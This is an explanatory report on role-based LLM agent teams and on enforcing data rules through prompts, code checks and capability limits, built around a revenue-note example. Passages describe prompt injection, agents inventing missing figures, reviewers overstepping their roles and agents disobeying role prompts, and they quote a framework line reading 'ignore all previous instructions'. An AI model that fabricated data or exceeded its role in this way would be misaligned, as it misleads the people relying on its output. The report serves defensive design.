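# Role-based LLM agent teams and their data rules: what role prompts enforce and what needs enforcement outside the model

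## What role-based agent teams are and where their rules are written

A role-based agent team is a group of programs, each running a large language model, that divide work by role. For example, one drafts an analysis, another checks its figures, and a third approves the result or sends it back. Plain-language instructions define each role and usually include the rules about data, such as using only the supplied figures, not filling in missing data, and citing the source.

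Developers usually take the surrounding code from a framework, a ready-made library for building agents. One well-known example is CrewAI. Pozo Ramos's *CrewAI* describes it as an open-source Python framework for "crews" of agents that share an objective, where each agent has a role, a goal and a backstory. A developer can easily type "never estimate a missing value" into one of those fields, but whether the agent obeys depends on what happens to that sentence afterwards.

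### From language model to agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text until a stop token is picked. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, writes this as a function *f* that assigns to each prompt ω a probability distribution *f*(ω) over output strings. Each call to the model draws one string from that distribution, so two calls with the same prompt can return different text, and the procedure does not guarantee that either is correct.

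A model on its own answers once and cannot open a file or query a database. For that it needs tool calls, which Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes as a contract between model and application. The developer lists the available operations and the format of their inputs. The model outputs a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, the developer's program runs the operation, and the result goes into the next prompt. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another request. The model never runs anything itself and never receives the tool's code, so an ordinary program handles each request and can reject it. The exceptions are a few tools, including web search, for which Anthropic's own servers run the operation and return the result directly to the model.

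An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools and read their results. The program that runs the loop is the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes a narrow sense of "harness", the execution loop alone, from a broad sense, everything except the model. The broad sense suits teams better because the same program that runs the tools also builds each agent's prompt and passes one agent's output to the next. If the harness logs every message and tool call, that log is the trace of the run.

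### How a role becomes text

A CrewAI developer fills in a role, a goal and a backstory for each agent, and a description and an expected output for each task. The role, goal and backstory do not switch on anything inside the model. The framework pastes them into templates. *CrewAI Slices, Prompts and Control*, a post on CrewAI's user forum with a log from June 2025, reproduces some of the template text: "You are {role}. {backstory}", and then "Your personal goal is: {goal}". For an agent that writes about revenue, the finished text might read:

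> You are Revenue Analyst. You have spent ten years writing notes for a finance committee and you never guess. Your personal goal is: summarise the year's revenue using only the supplied figures.

The task description and the expected output go into a second message. When another agent takes over, its prompt can also include the first agent's work, under the line "This is the context you're working with". The model therefore receives the ban on guessing, the invented ten years of experience and the first agent's draft in the same form, as text.

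The developer writes only part of that text. CrewAI's *Customizing Prompts* warns that the framework adds its own default instructions. For agents without tools, these include "I MUST use these formats, my job depends on it!" The forum poster logged the messages sent to the model and found a sentence beginning "you MUST return the actual complete content", which the poster had already deleted from the template file. CrewAI advises developers to inspect the generated prompt before they deploy a crew, and supplies the code to print it. This check is useful because an unseen line may contradict a rule. In its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic cautions that when two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

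Text can also drop out when a request exceeds the model's context window, the amount it can take in at once. By default, CrewAI then summarises the earlier conversation, which can lose exact details. CrewAI recommends turning this off for financial analysis, so that an overlong run stops with an error instead.

### Why the text makes behaviour likelier without guaranteeing it

A role prompt is the part of an agent's prompt that defines its job and what it may not do, and it does affect the agent's behaviour. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) ran teams of a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer on hard mathematics and science problems. In one condition, each agent had its own role prompt; the Planner's, for example, forbade it to state a final answer. In another, all three agents received the same generic prompt. Teams with role prompts specialised, and most of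 that division of labour disappeared when the roles were removed. Part of the difference comes from the generic prompt, which asked each agent for its current best answer, but in both conditions only the text of the prompts determined which agent did what.

Such an effect does not guarantee that a model will follow its role prompt. Yang and colleagues describe the prompt's clauses as prose "with nothing to make them bind," so a model may keep to its part or solve the entire problem in every role. They also cite earlier work that found agents disobeying their role specifications.

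In Gross's notation, adding a rule *r* to a prompt ω changes the output distribution from *f*(ω) to *f*(ω*r*). The new distribution may give less probability to outputs that break the rule, but no step in the procedure sets that probability to zero. Agent teams make many calls, so even a small chance of a breach per call adds up over a run. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of its calls and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 50 calls is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real breaches probably cluster on awkward inputs, so this estimate is only a rough guide.

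Better wording improves compliance up to a point. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) covers cases in which a user's request conflicts with a rule in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Models followed a simply worded rule 78.3% of the time on average. Compliance rose to 93.2% with a stricter version that more explicitly rejected attempts to override the rule, then fell to 85.0% with the strictest version. Between the second wording and the third, DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 70.6% to 82.0%. A rule tuned on one model may therefore work less well on another.

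Strong models can score close to perfect in such tests. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 complied 98.4% of the time with the simple wording and 100% with the stricter one. That is good enough for many purposes, but the result covers only the scenarios tested. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing can sample a model's behaviour but cannot establish it.

The job title may be the least useful part of the prompt. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports an experiment that gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, various professional labels and held everything else fixed. No label improved performance over having no role at all. Because the model is so weak, this result matters less than the paper's distinction between roles that name an identity, such as "You are a careful validator", and roles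 that bind a capability, such as a tool that only one agent can call.

Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) concedes that the model will follow a written instruction most of the time but can fail to do so in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after a prompt injection, which is text planted in a file or web page that the model then treats as an instruction. When something must never happen, Anthropic writes, "an instruction is the wrong tool". The admission is easier to believe because a company has little reason to understate how well its own product follows instructions.

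### Data rules and the revenue note

A data rule sets which data an agent may use and how it must treat them. Some rules limit the sources, such as a ban on anything dated after a cutoff. Others govern what the agent writes, such as a requirement that each figure appear with the row it came from.

Take a team of three agents that has to write a short note on a company's revenue for the year. Its only source is this table:

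| Quarter | Revenue (millions) |
|---|---|
| Q1 | 120 |
| Q2 | 126 |
| Q3 | missing |
| Q4 | 141 |

The analyst writes the note. The validator checks its figures against the table. The reviewer judges the finished note and approves or rejects it. The team works under five rules:

1. Use only the figures in the table.
2. Report a missing value as missing.
3. Give figures exactly, each with its row.
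4. Use nothing dated after the table's cutoff date.
5. The reviewer may not edit the note.

Rule 4 matters if, for example, the company publishes its Q3 revenue a month after the cutoff. A note that includes the new figure may be more accurate, but it no longer shows what a reader of the table could have known on the cutoff date. Rule 5, unlike the others, concerns the division of work. If a reviewer rewrites a sentence and then approves it, no other agent has checked the new version. This is role overstepping, in which an agent does work that the team's design assigns to another role.

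A note that follows the rules contains three quarterly figures, a statement that Q3 is missing, and no total for the year. At most, it can add that the three known quarters sum to 387.

Suppose the analyst fills the gap with the average of Q2 and Q4, entering 133.5 for Q3 and reporting a yearly total of 520.5. The arithmetic is correct, and 133.5 is plausible because it continues a steady rise through the year. But that figure isn't in the table, so the analyst has broken the first two rules, and it can't follow the third because there is no row to cite. If it had averaged all three known quarters instead, it would have entered 129 and reported 516. Both methods are defensible, and the 4.5 million difference between the totals comes entirely from the choice of method.

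The analyst's prompt gives it the goal of summarizing the year's revenue, and such a summary normally includes a total. The data rule, a few words later, makes a total impossible. Both are text in the same prompt, so the output depends on which influences the model more. The draft then goes to the other two agents, and 133.5 looks the same to them as the three genuine figures around it unless the note also includes its provenance, the record of where a figure came from and what the agent did to it.

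### Three levels of assurance

How the harness treats the rule determines what would have stopped the analyst. Weng and colleagues examined 40 open-source agent systems and grade constraints by how strongly the program enforces them, ordering the grades by who or what can break the constraints.

The prompt-only rule is the weakest kind. The program includes it in the prompt but never checks whether the model followed it. The rule fails whenever the model errs or injected text contains a conflicting instruction. A stray comment in the revenue file reading "estimate any blanks" might be enough to break it.

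A code-checked rule is one that the program tests, rejecting or repairing any output that breaks it. A short script could compare each quarterly figure in the note with the table and send the draft back because it gives a value for Q3. Neither a model error nor an injected instruction can change what the script tests. Weng and colleagues hold that a rule at this level fails only through a bug in the check, but "bug" here has to include a check that tests too little. A script that only checks whether the four quarters add up to the stated total would accept 520.5, because the sum is correct.

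With a capability-bound rule, the agent lacks the tool, file or permission it would need to commit the breach. According to the same paper, this level does not fail at all, but that holds only as long as the developer has found every route to the breach. For example, taking away the reviewer's editing tool does not fully enforce rule 5 if the harness publishes whatever text the reviewer returns, because the reviewer can still edit the note by returning a different one. Yang and colleagues closed that route in one version of their team by leaving the Reviewer's output format without a field for an answer and passing on the Executor's answer word for word when the Reviewer accepted it.

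The wording of a rule does not determine its level. "The reviewer may not edit the note" can be a request, a check that compares two files, or a restriction on which fields exist. But some rules cannot be fully enforced even at the strongest level. Without web search, the analyst cannot look up a later Q3 figure, but it may still have one from its training data. No permission setting can stop a model from averaging 126 and 141.

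A prompt alone cannot guarantee any of the five rules, because a model's output is certain to meet a condition only when the program around it checks or limits that output. But checks take effort to write and can reject good work, and for a low-stakes note, an instruction that a model follows nearly every time may be enough. The practical question is therefore which rules the prompt enforces well enough and which need enforcement outside the model.

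## Dividing analysis, validation and review among agents

A rule such as "the reviewer may not edit the note" makes sense only after a developer has decided which agent drafts, which one checks, and what each can see. In CrewAI, developers make these decisions by defining agents, tasks and a process. A task is one assignment, and the process sets the order of tasks and who assigns them.

CrewAI changes quickly, so older guides can be wrong. Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026) lists version 1.15.43, dated 19 November 2026, and the earlier version 1.15.29 changed how every agent handles long conversations and large tool results. *What is crewAI?*, by Winland, Syed and Gutowska, still describes the framework as built on LangChain, another agent library, but CrewAI now states that it does not depend on LangChain.

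### One task, from file to prompt

In a new CrewAI project, each agent has its own file containing its role, goal and backstory. A separate file, `crew.jsonc`, lists the tasks. For the team that writes the revenue note, that file could look like this:

```jsonc
{
  "agents": ["analyst", "validator", "reviewer"],
  "tasks": [
    {
      "name": "draft_note",
      "description": "Write a short revenue note from this table: {table}",
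      "expected_output": "Each known figure with its row. Missing values reported as missing.",
      "agent": "analyst"
    },
    {
      "name": "check_figures",
      "description": "Compare every figure in the note with this table: {table}",
      "expected_output": "A list of the figures that do not match.",
      "agent": "validator",
      "context": ["draft_note"]
    },
    {
      "name": "review_note",
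      "description": "Approve or reject the note. Do not edit it.",
      "expected_output": "APPROVE or REJECT, with a reason.",
      "agent": "reviewer",
      "context": ["draft_note", "check_figures"]
    }
  ],
  "process": "sequential",
  "inputs": {"table": "Q1 120; Q2 126; Q3 missing; Q4 141"}
}
```

When the developer starts the crew, CrewAI replaces `{table}` with the table and runs the tasks from top to bottom. The `context` line determines which earlier outputs go into an agent's prompt. According to CrewAI's *Tasks*, the program rejects a file in which a task takes context from a later task.

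Suppose the analyst has again filled the gap with 133.5. With the template wording in *CrewAI Slices, Prompts and Control*, the validator's task message would read roughly as follows:

> Compare every figure in the note with this table: Q1 120; Q2 126; Q3 missing; Q4 141
>
> This is the expected criteria for your final answer: A list of the figures that do not match.
>
> This is the context you're working with: Revenue rose from 120 in Q1 to 126, 133.5 and 141, a total of 520.5 for the year.

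The validator can catch the error because its task description includes the table. If the developer had left out `{table}`, the validator would be told to compare the draft with a table it couldn't see. The reviewer already has this problem, since it receives the draft and the validator's list but not the table.

Unless the developer picks another model, all three agents run on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, the default in CrewAI's *Overview of an Agent*. The team is then one network called with three different texts. The settings around those texts differ a good deal in what they do:

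| Setting | What CrewAI does with it | Text or program? |
|---|---|---|
| `role`, `goal`, `backstory` | Pastes them into the agent's prompt | Text |
| `description`, `expected_output` | Pastes them into the task message | Text |
| `markdown`, `inject_date` | Adds formatting instructions or today's date to the prompt | Text |
| `context` | Selects the earlier outputs that enter the prompt | Program |
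| `tools` | Determines which tools the model can call | Program |
| `allow_delegation` | Adds or withholds two tools for contacting other agents | Program |
| `max_iter`, `max_execution_time` | Limits the number of attempts or the running time | Program |
| `guardrail` | Runs a Python function on the output, or has a model judge it | Program, or a second prompt |

The program doesn't enforce `expected_output` as a specification, although the name is easy to misread that way. The `inject_date` setting is also easy to misread. It gives the model today's date, but it doesn't supply the table's cutoff date or keep later data out, so it doesn't enforce the cutoff rule.

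The program acts on the form of an answer only if the developer declares a data structure. An example appears in one of CrewAI's own test recordings from September 2024, a copy of which is hosted by Glama, a website that lists AI tools. The task is to score an article title from 1 to 5, and the declared structure has a single field, an integer called `score`. After the agents finish, a further model call converts their answer into that structure. The structure sets no range for the integer, so the limits exist only in the prompt. For the revenue note, a structure that required a number for Q3 could do harm, because the analyst could complete it only by inventing one.

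A program setting can also work by sending the model more text. When an agent reaches its maximum number of attempts, which is 25 by default, CrewAI asks it for its best answer. In the template file in *CrewAI Slices, Prompts and Control*, a 2025 copy that the poster had partly edited, this request includes the words "You'll ignore all previous instructions, stop using any tools". Those previous instructions include every data rule in the prompt. An analyst agent that has used up its attempts on a difficult table would get this message when it is most likely to guess. Anyone who relies on prompt-only rules should check whether the installed version still contains that sentence, and replace it if so.

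### Who hands out the work

The example uses the default sequential process, in which the developer assigns each task to an agent and fixes the order. In the hierarchical process, a manager agent does this instead. According to CrewAI, tasks are then not assigned in advance, so the manager allocates them based on the agents' capabilities, reviews the outputs and judges whether each task is complete. The developer can write the manager's role or let CrewAI generate it.

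The same 2024 test recording shows how this affects a task before it reaches the worker. The version is old, but its tools are recognisable in the current documentation. The manager's prompt describes a seasoned manager and includes the words "Even though you don't perform tasks by yourself". The manager has two tools, one for delegating work to a coworker and one for asking a coworker a question. The only coworker is an agent called Scorer.

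The original task was to give a title an integer score from 1 to 5. The manager asked Scorer for the score and added, as context, that the team needed to judge the title's "quality, relevance, and appeal", criteria no one had mentioned before. Scorer received this question and context, plus a stock line asking for its best answer to its coworker, but not the original statement of the expected output. It replied with a paragraph and a score of 4, and the manager returned "4".

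Nothing went wrong in this run, but the worker saw the manager's paraphrase of the task. In the revenue team, an instruction to report missing values as missing would reach the analyst only if the manager repeated it or the developer had put it in the analyst's role prompt. A team with data rules is therefore better off using the sequential process, or at least putting the rules in each agent's prompt.

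The hierarchical process also separates duties less strictly than its name suggests. A manager that allocates tasks freely can send the check to the agent that wrote the draft. The rule that the manager does not perform tasks exists only in the prompt. In the recording, the format allowed the manager to write a final answer at any point, without asking Scorer first. CrewAI's *Hierarchical Process* lists result validation among the manager's functions, but the manager in the recording had no tool for looking anything up, so it could validate a reply only by reading it.

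Agents can also delegate outside the hierarchical process. CrewAI's *Collaboration* explains that `allow_delegation` gives an agent the same two tools, and that the developer must turn it on. The developer can write guidelines for using them into the agent's backstory, such as telling a senior developer agent to escalate only blocking issues to the project manager, but the agent can disregard these. To prevent endless delegation loops, CrewAI recommends setting `allow_delegation` to false for specialists, which leaves them without the tools they need to delegate.

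The revenue team is safer with delegation off. With it on, the reviewer could ask the analyst for a figure after the validator had finished, and then use the answer unvalidated.

### When ordinary code controls the order

CrewAI's alternative to a crew is a flow, a Python program in which ordinary functions call agents, or whole crews, at chosen points. The developer marks which function starts, which one runs after another finishes, and which one picks the next branch. The flow also keeps a shared state, a set of named values that any function can read and change.

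In CrewAI's market analysis example, a crew of an analyst and a researcher produces an analysis with a confidence score. A routing function then reads the score from the shared state. If it is above 0.8, a second crew develops a strategy; otherwise, the flow calls for more data. Code enforces this threshold, so no model can bypass it.

However, the printed example never copies the crew's score into the state, so the confidence stays at its initial value of 0 and the flow requests more data every time. Adding the missing line would fix this bug, but the code would still be applying a threshold to an unchecked number written by a language model. A branch gives real assurance only when the value it reads comes from a test, such as a comparison of the note with the table.

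A flow suits the revenue note. One function loads the table, and the analyst writes a draft. The validator doesn't need to be an agent, because a second function can compare the draft's figures with the table and return the draft if any are wrong. The reviewer then returns only a verdict, and a last function publishes the analyst's text unchanged.

CrewAI also advises developers to call an agent directly from the flow when a step needs only one, and to keep crews for steps that benefit from several agents working together. Its task design guide recommends spending 80% of effort on tasks and 20% on agents, on the grounds that a good task with a mediocre agent works better than a mediocre task with a good agent. CrewAI offers no experiment to back that ratio, but research on role prompts gives it some support.

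### How other frameworks divide work

The 2023 frameworks that popularized role-based teams differed in how much they left to the agents. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired two agents, one playing a user who gives instructions and the other an assistant who carries them out. The program alternated their turns, while the prompts defined their relationship. The prompts included the command "Never flip roles!" because assistants sometimes began giving instructions.

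*MetaGPT*, by Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), gave a team of software-writing agents fixed operating procedures. A product manager writes a requirements document, an architect turns it into a design, a project manager breaks the design into tasks, an engineer writes the code, and a quality engineer tests it. The agents publish structured documents to a shared pool, and each role subscribes to the kinds it needs, so the engineer works from a design document instead of a long chat about the design.

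In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the conversation between agents but divided it into steps covering design, coding and testing. Exactly two agents talk at each step, for example a reviewer and a programmer. Later pairs receive the result of an earlier conversation, so they don't have to read all of it.

*AutoGen*, which Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) developed with Microsoft, is a toolkit for building agent teams. In its best-known arrangement, the group chat, several agents share one conversation. The developer can let a model choose each speaker, have the agents take turns in a fixed order, or write a function that picks the next one.

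CrewAI, a competitor of ChatDev and AutoGen, criticises ChatDev's process as rigid and AutoGen for lacking a built-in concept of a process. But a rigid process is an advantage for a team with a mandatory check, because a model that chooses the next speaker can skip the validator.

Later frameworks set more of the order of steps in code. In October 2025 Microsoft introduced Agent Framework, the successor to its agent libraries AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. It still offers group chats but adds workflows, which are graphs with agents and ordinary functions as nodes and connections that determine where each message can go. A workflow can also pause until a person approves the next step.

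LangGraph, from the company behind LangChain, is built around such graphs. Each node reads a shared state and returns changes to it. A node can be an agent or a few lines of plain code. Where the path branches, a function written by the developer picks the branch, although it may base that choice only on a model's output.

The OpenAI Agents SDK, released in March 2025, leaves more of the routing to the model. The developer lists the agents to which each agent may hand off, and the model hands off by calling a tool. The receiving agent then takes over the conversation. Alternatively, one agent can call another as a tool and get its answer back. If the analyst calls the validator this way, the analyst controls whether the validator runs and what happens to its objections. A developer who wants the check to run every time has to call the validator from code.

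| Framework | What the code fixes | What it leaves to a model |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, sequential | Task order, assigned agent, context | How each agent does its task |
| CrewAI, hierarchical | The manager's tools and the list of agents | Who gets which task, in what wording |
| CrewAI flow | Order, branches, shared state | The work inside each step |
| CAMEL | Alternating turns | Who leads and who follows |
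| MetaGPT | Order of roles, documents each one receives | The documents' content |
| ChatDev | Phases, and which pair talks in each | The course of each conversation |
| AutoGen group chat | Members, maximum length | The next speaker, unless the developer fixes it |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Connections between steps in a workflow | The work inside each step |
| LangGraph | Nodes, connections, shared state | The work inside each node |
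| OpenAI Agents SDK | Permitted handoffs and tools | Whether and when to hand off |

*TradingAgents*, a system by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), combines several of these ideas in a financial team. Four analyst agents study company fundamentals, news, sentiment and price patterns, each with its own data tools. Two researcher agents then debate the analysts' reports, one arguing for buying and the other against. A trader agent proposes a decision, three risk agents with aggressive, neutral and conservative outlooks debate it, and a final agent approves or rejects the trade. The published software runs on LangGraph and fixes the sequence and the number of debate rounds.

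The program partly enforces the analysts' division of labour, because the news agent and the price agent can fetch different data. The debaters differ mainly in their instructions, as do the three risk agents. The name "risk role" may mislead anyone used to a trading desk, because a conservative agent can only argue against an oversized trade, while a position limit in code would block it whatever the agents wrote.

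### Does the persona improve the answer?

Most role prompts open with a persona, such as "You are a senior financial analyst". An agent given a new persona usually also gets different material and tools, so a better result from a team of specialists could come from the persona, the material or the tools. Experiments that changed only the persona have had discouraging results.

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested 162 personas on 2,410 factual questions with models from four families. Adding a persona to the system prompt did not improve overall accuracy over using none. Choosing the best persona for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy considerably, but methods for predicting that persona in advance often did no better than choosing at random. The improvement from choosing afterwards is weak evidence that personas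 help, because with 162 attempts at each question, at least one would often be correct by chance.

*Playing Pretend* (2025), by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, repeated that study's exercise with six newer models and much harder multiple-choice questions, including graduate-level science. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject made no significant difference, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Personas with little knowledge, such as a small child, often lowered accuracy. The expert-persona result fits the null result for professional labels in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*.

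A persona can lower accuracy more easily than raise it, probably because it can keep a model from using what it has learned, but a job title adds no facts. For example, mentioning ten years of experience in the revenue analyst's backstory gives the model no information about revenue.

These experiments mostly measure answers to self-contained questions. They provide little evidence on whether a persona changes what an agent does in a longer job, such as whether it opens a file before writing. *Talk Less, Call Right* (Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2025) studied something close to this in a 2025 competition for game characters that hold conversations and call tools. It used GPT-4o-mini, the only model the competition allowed.

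Their agents tended to stay in character and neglect the task. In a sample of 13 turns, they counted 6 missed tool calls and 5 clear cases in which the agent spoke in character before making its call. In one exchange, a player asked to join a quest, and the character replied, "Great! You are accepted." The agent had not called a tool, so nothing in the game supported the answer. Similarly, a model given the role of a confident expert analyst may say what such an expert would say but skip the lookup needed to support it.

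The sample is tiny and the model is weak, so the rate means little, but the comparison between prompts is more useful. On the part of the competition that tested tool use, the baseline scored 0.442 and a prompt with added role and persona details scored 0.451. A prompt with explicit rules of procedure, including a rule to call the tool before writing any text, scored 0.531. Ruangtanusak and colleagues call part of this design "hard-enforced function calling", but it consists largely of a prompt with instructions in capital letters. The limits are also inconsistent, since the rules allow one call per turn while the prompt mentions a "hard cap" of 4. The paper also describes a wrapper that rejects calls with invalid parameters, a rule checked in code. Even the best configuration got the tool's name exactly right only 30.8% of the time, and its arguments 23.1%.

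One of the paper's success stories shows how a rule that limits tool use to save effort can conflict with a rule that requires exact figures. When asked about the strength of a bow, the earlier version made two calls and answered that its attack was 8. The improved version made a single call, as instructed, and described the bow's power as "well-suited for quick hunts". The new answer is more conversational and took fewer calls, but it omits the figure.

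### What happens when researchers remove the roles

Several studies measure the effect of removing roles from agent teams, but they differ in what they remove. Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from ChatDev's prompts and kept the phases. This did more harm than any other change they tested. The share of generated programs that ran fell from about 0.88 to 0.58, while a measure of code completeness barely changed.

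That result is weaker evidence for personas than it appears. The programmer's role included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the agent fell back on plain command-line programs. This preference was a product requirement, which a developer could have put in the task description, where it would be easier to find and check.

Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT with an engineer alone, then added the product manager, architect and project manager. With more roles, the code ran more reliably and people had to correct it less often, at a somewhat higher cost. Each added role also brought another document and more model calls. The experiment therefore supports planning before coding, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the architect's persona and how much from the architect's design document.

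The 2026 experiment by Yang, Thakur and colleagues better isolates the effect of the prompt text because the team kept its three agents when the role prompts were removed. Most of the division of labour disappeared. This result concerns how agents divide the work, not whether their answers are correct. Together, these studies suggest that the useful part of a role prompt is its instructions about what to produce, what to leave to other agents, and what to do first. The persona seems to add little, although it may still help set the tone, and a distinct name for each agent makes a trace easier to read.

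### Narrower context and fewer tools

The other two possible benefits of a role depend on settings that the program applies. One is a narrower context. The validator in the revenue team needs the table and the draft, but not the analyst's explanation of why an average was reasonable. CrewAI's `context` list selects which earlier outputs an agent receives, and MetaGPT's subscriptions do much the same. LangGraph nodes, by contrast, can normally read all of the shared state unless the developer restricts what they receive.

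Giving an agent less context helps only if it still gets the data it needs. Since version 1.15.29, when a tool returns more than a quarter of the context window, a CrewAI agent receives a short preview and has to read the rest in sections. An agent that stops at the preview writes its analysis from part of the data. CrewAI calculates the threshold from 85% of the model's listed window. For many models missing from its catalogue, it assumes a window of 8,192 tokens and uses 6,963 of them. The preview then replaces any result over roughly 1,740 tokens, about the size of a modest table, even if the model's actual window could hold a whole book. The developer can turn this behaviour off, and the setting is worth checking for a team that must use every row.

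Tool access can limit what an agent in a given role can do, for example when only the analyst can query the sales database. CrewAI can also limit tools by task, so the same agent might have access to the database while drafting but not during a later revision.

But an agent can have more tools than its configuration file lists. Turning on delegation adds two, and a large tool result adds one for reading the remainder. With CrewAI's optional spreadsheet support installed, an agent whose input contains the web address of a spreadsheet also gets tools to inspect and query that file. These tools are useful for exact figures, because the program computes totals over every row instead of leaving the arithmetic to the model, but they also give the agent access to new data. CrewAI restricts the agent to addresses in its own input and excludes any that a model or tool produces. However, when the developer's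 code passes one agent's output to the next as input, the addresses in that output are allowed. If the analyst's draft linked to a spreadsheet published after the cutoff date, a validator called from a flow could open it and confirm the forbidden figure.

A developer can easily test how much the personas contribute to a particular team by replacing each backstory with one neutral line, keeping the instructions, context and tools unchanged, and running the same cases several times with both versions. If the results match, the developer can remove the backstories, which leaves less text that could contradict a data rule. The developer can then restore the original prompts and give every agent the same tools. If the reviewer now starts querying the database, it had stayed in its role because it lacked the tool to do so.

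## Writing data rules so that a breach can be detected

After giving each agent its task, context and tools, the developer still has to write the data rules. A validator can check a rule only if someone who has the note, the table and the trace can tell whether an agent broke it. An instruction such as "be careful with the figures" is too vague to check.

Published rules often fail this test. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. They found that 61% stated no requirements for the agent's behaviour and another 24% stated only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". One benchmark with a checkable rule concerned an airline agent that cannot help once the customer has flown any part of the trip. The airline's records show whether this has happened. They report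 that the few benchmarks with checkable requirements all concerned agents built for one domain. A team that only writes revenue notes also has the advantage of working in one domain.

### What code can decide

A rule is syntactic if code can check it by comparing text, numbers, dates or log entries, and semantic if a person or a model has to interpret what a passage means. For example, "Give revenue in millions" is syntactic, while "do not exaggerate the growth" is semantic.

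Many rules need to be checked by both a model and code. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models follow the long instructions in real agent prompts, gives the example of a minimum length for an abstract. A model finds the abstract in the answer, and code counts its words. If the model picks out the wrong passage, even an exact count doesn't show whether the abstract is long enough.

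Most rules leave something for code to examine, but few are specific enough to check as written. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. Of these, 83% were observable, meaning they left evidence in a file's contents, a single command or a sequence of events. The other 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style. Only 26.4% of the observable rules were self-contained. Most of the rest required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and some depended on the current request, such as whether the user had given approval.

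A language-model pipeline sorted the statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100. All the projects are software projects, so the percentages may not apply to data work, but the revenue team has the same problem because code cannot apply a cutoff until somebody supplies the date.

A check also needs its evidence to exist when it runs. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns a user's corrections of a coding agent into lasting rules, bars any check that runs before an action from relying on a file the action will create. It tests each check on labelled examples and activates the check only if it matches every label. If a rule is clear but no check proves reliable, the rule stays in the prompt as guidance. The rule "Do not exaggerate the growth" can reasonably stay there too, as long as nobody counts it as a checked rule.

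### Nine common data rules

| Rule | What a breach looks like | Record that reveals it | Can code decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the supplied sources | A figure comes from a web search or the model's training data | Every file and tool result in the trace, and a source for each figure | Yes for files and searches. Remembered facts leave no log entry, so code can only flag figures without a source |
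| Do not invent or fill in values | The note gives 133.5 for Q3 | The original table with its gaps, and the code behind each number | Yes for numbers. Claims that merely imply a value need judgment |
| Copy figures exactly | 126 becomes 162 or "about 130" | The source cell, with its unit and sign | Yes, once the rule fixes the rounding |
| Cite the source | The agent never retrieved the cited document, or the document does not support the claim | The retrieved documents and the cited passage | Yes for retrieval. Support often needs judgment |
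| Declare substitutions | The agent replaces an unavailable dataset with a similar one and does not mention it | The identifiers of the dataset requested and the dataset delivered | Yes for the swap. Whether it matters needs judgment |
| Use no later data | The agent uses a document published after the cutoff | The cutoff and each document's publication date | Yes for documents, but not for the model's memory |
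| Keep test data out of training | A predictive model learns from rows reserved for testing it | The row identifiers in each set, and the code that prepared them | Yes for identical rows. Indirect leaks often need judgment |
| Only read the data | The agent changes or deletes a source file | File fingerprints from before and after the run, and the log of write operations | Yes |
| Pass on no personal data | A customer's name reaches another agent or an outside service | Every outgoing message and tool argument | Yes for fixed formats such as card numbers. Descriptions that identify someone need judgment |

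The ban on later data is easy to word badly because a figure has at least two dates, including the end of the period it covers and the day it was published. If the cutoff is 15 October, a check on the period would accept a Q3 figure published in November, because the quarter ended before the cutoff. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking the claims of financial agents, uses the publication date instead. Its code looks up when each cited filing became public, treats a date after the cutoff as a violation, and abstains if it cannot find the date.

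Test data can also leak into training data without any rows being copied. An agent might fill the gaps in a dataset with the average of all its rows before setting some rows aside for testing. The filled-in values in the training rows would then depend partly on the test rows. Comparing row identifiers would show no overlap, so the developer needs the preparation code and the order in which it ran to detect the leak.

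For supplied sources and substitutions, the record has to include both what the agent requested and what it received. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate-data tool that stored downloaded files for reuse but left the months out of each file's label. When an agent later asked for the whole year, the tool returned a file covering only June to August and reported success. That partial data became the baseline for a comparison of climate models. Nothing the agent read showed that months were missing, so even an obedient agent would have broken the rule.

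### Rewriting the revenue team's rules

To make the revenue team's rules checkable, the developer can have the analyst return a short list of figures along with the note. Each entry names a quarter, its value and the row it came from. The five rules can then name conditions that someone could observe:

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the figures in the table | Every revenue figure is a cell in the table or a sum of cells that the note names | Figures in the note and list against the table |
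| Report a missing value as missing | The list has an entry for every quarter. If the table has no number, the entry reads "missing" and the note gives no yearly total | The list and note against the table |
| Give figures exactly, each with its row | Each entry repeats the table's digits and unit and names the row | Each entry against its row |
| Use nothing dated after the cutoff | No agent opens a file published after 15 October. A file without a known publication date counts as a breach | Files in the trace against their publication dates |
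| The reviewer may not edit the note | The published note matches the analyst's last draft character for character | The two texts |

The original rule left unclear whether a sum counts as a figure "in the table". The first rewrite allows addition, but no other operation, and requires the note to name the cells. If readers need growth rates, the developer has to add that calculation to the rule.

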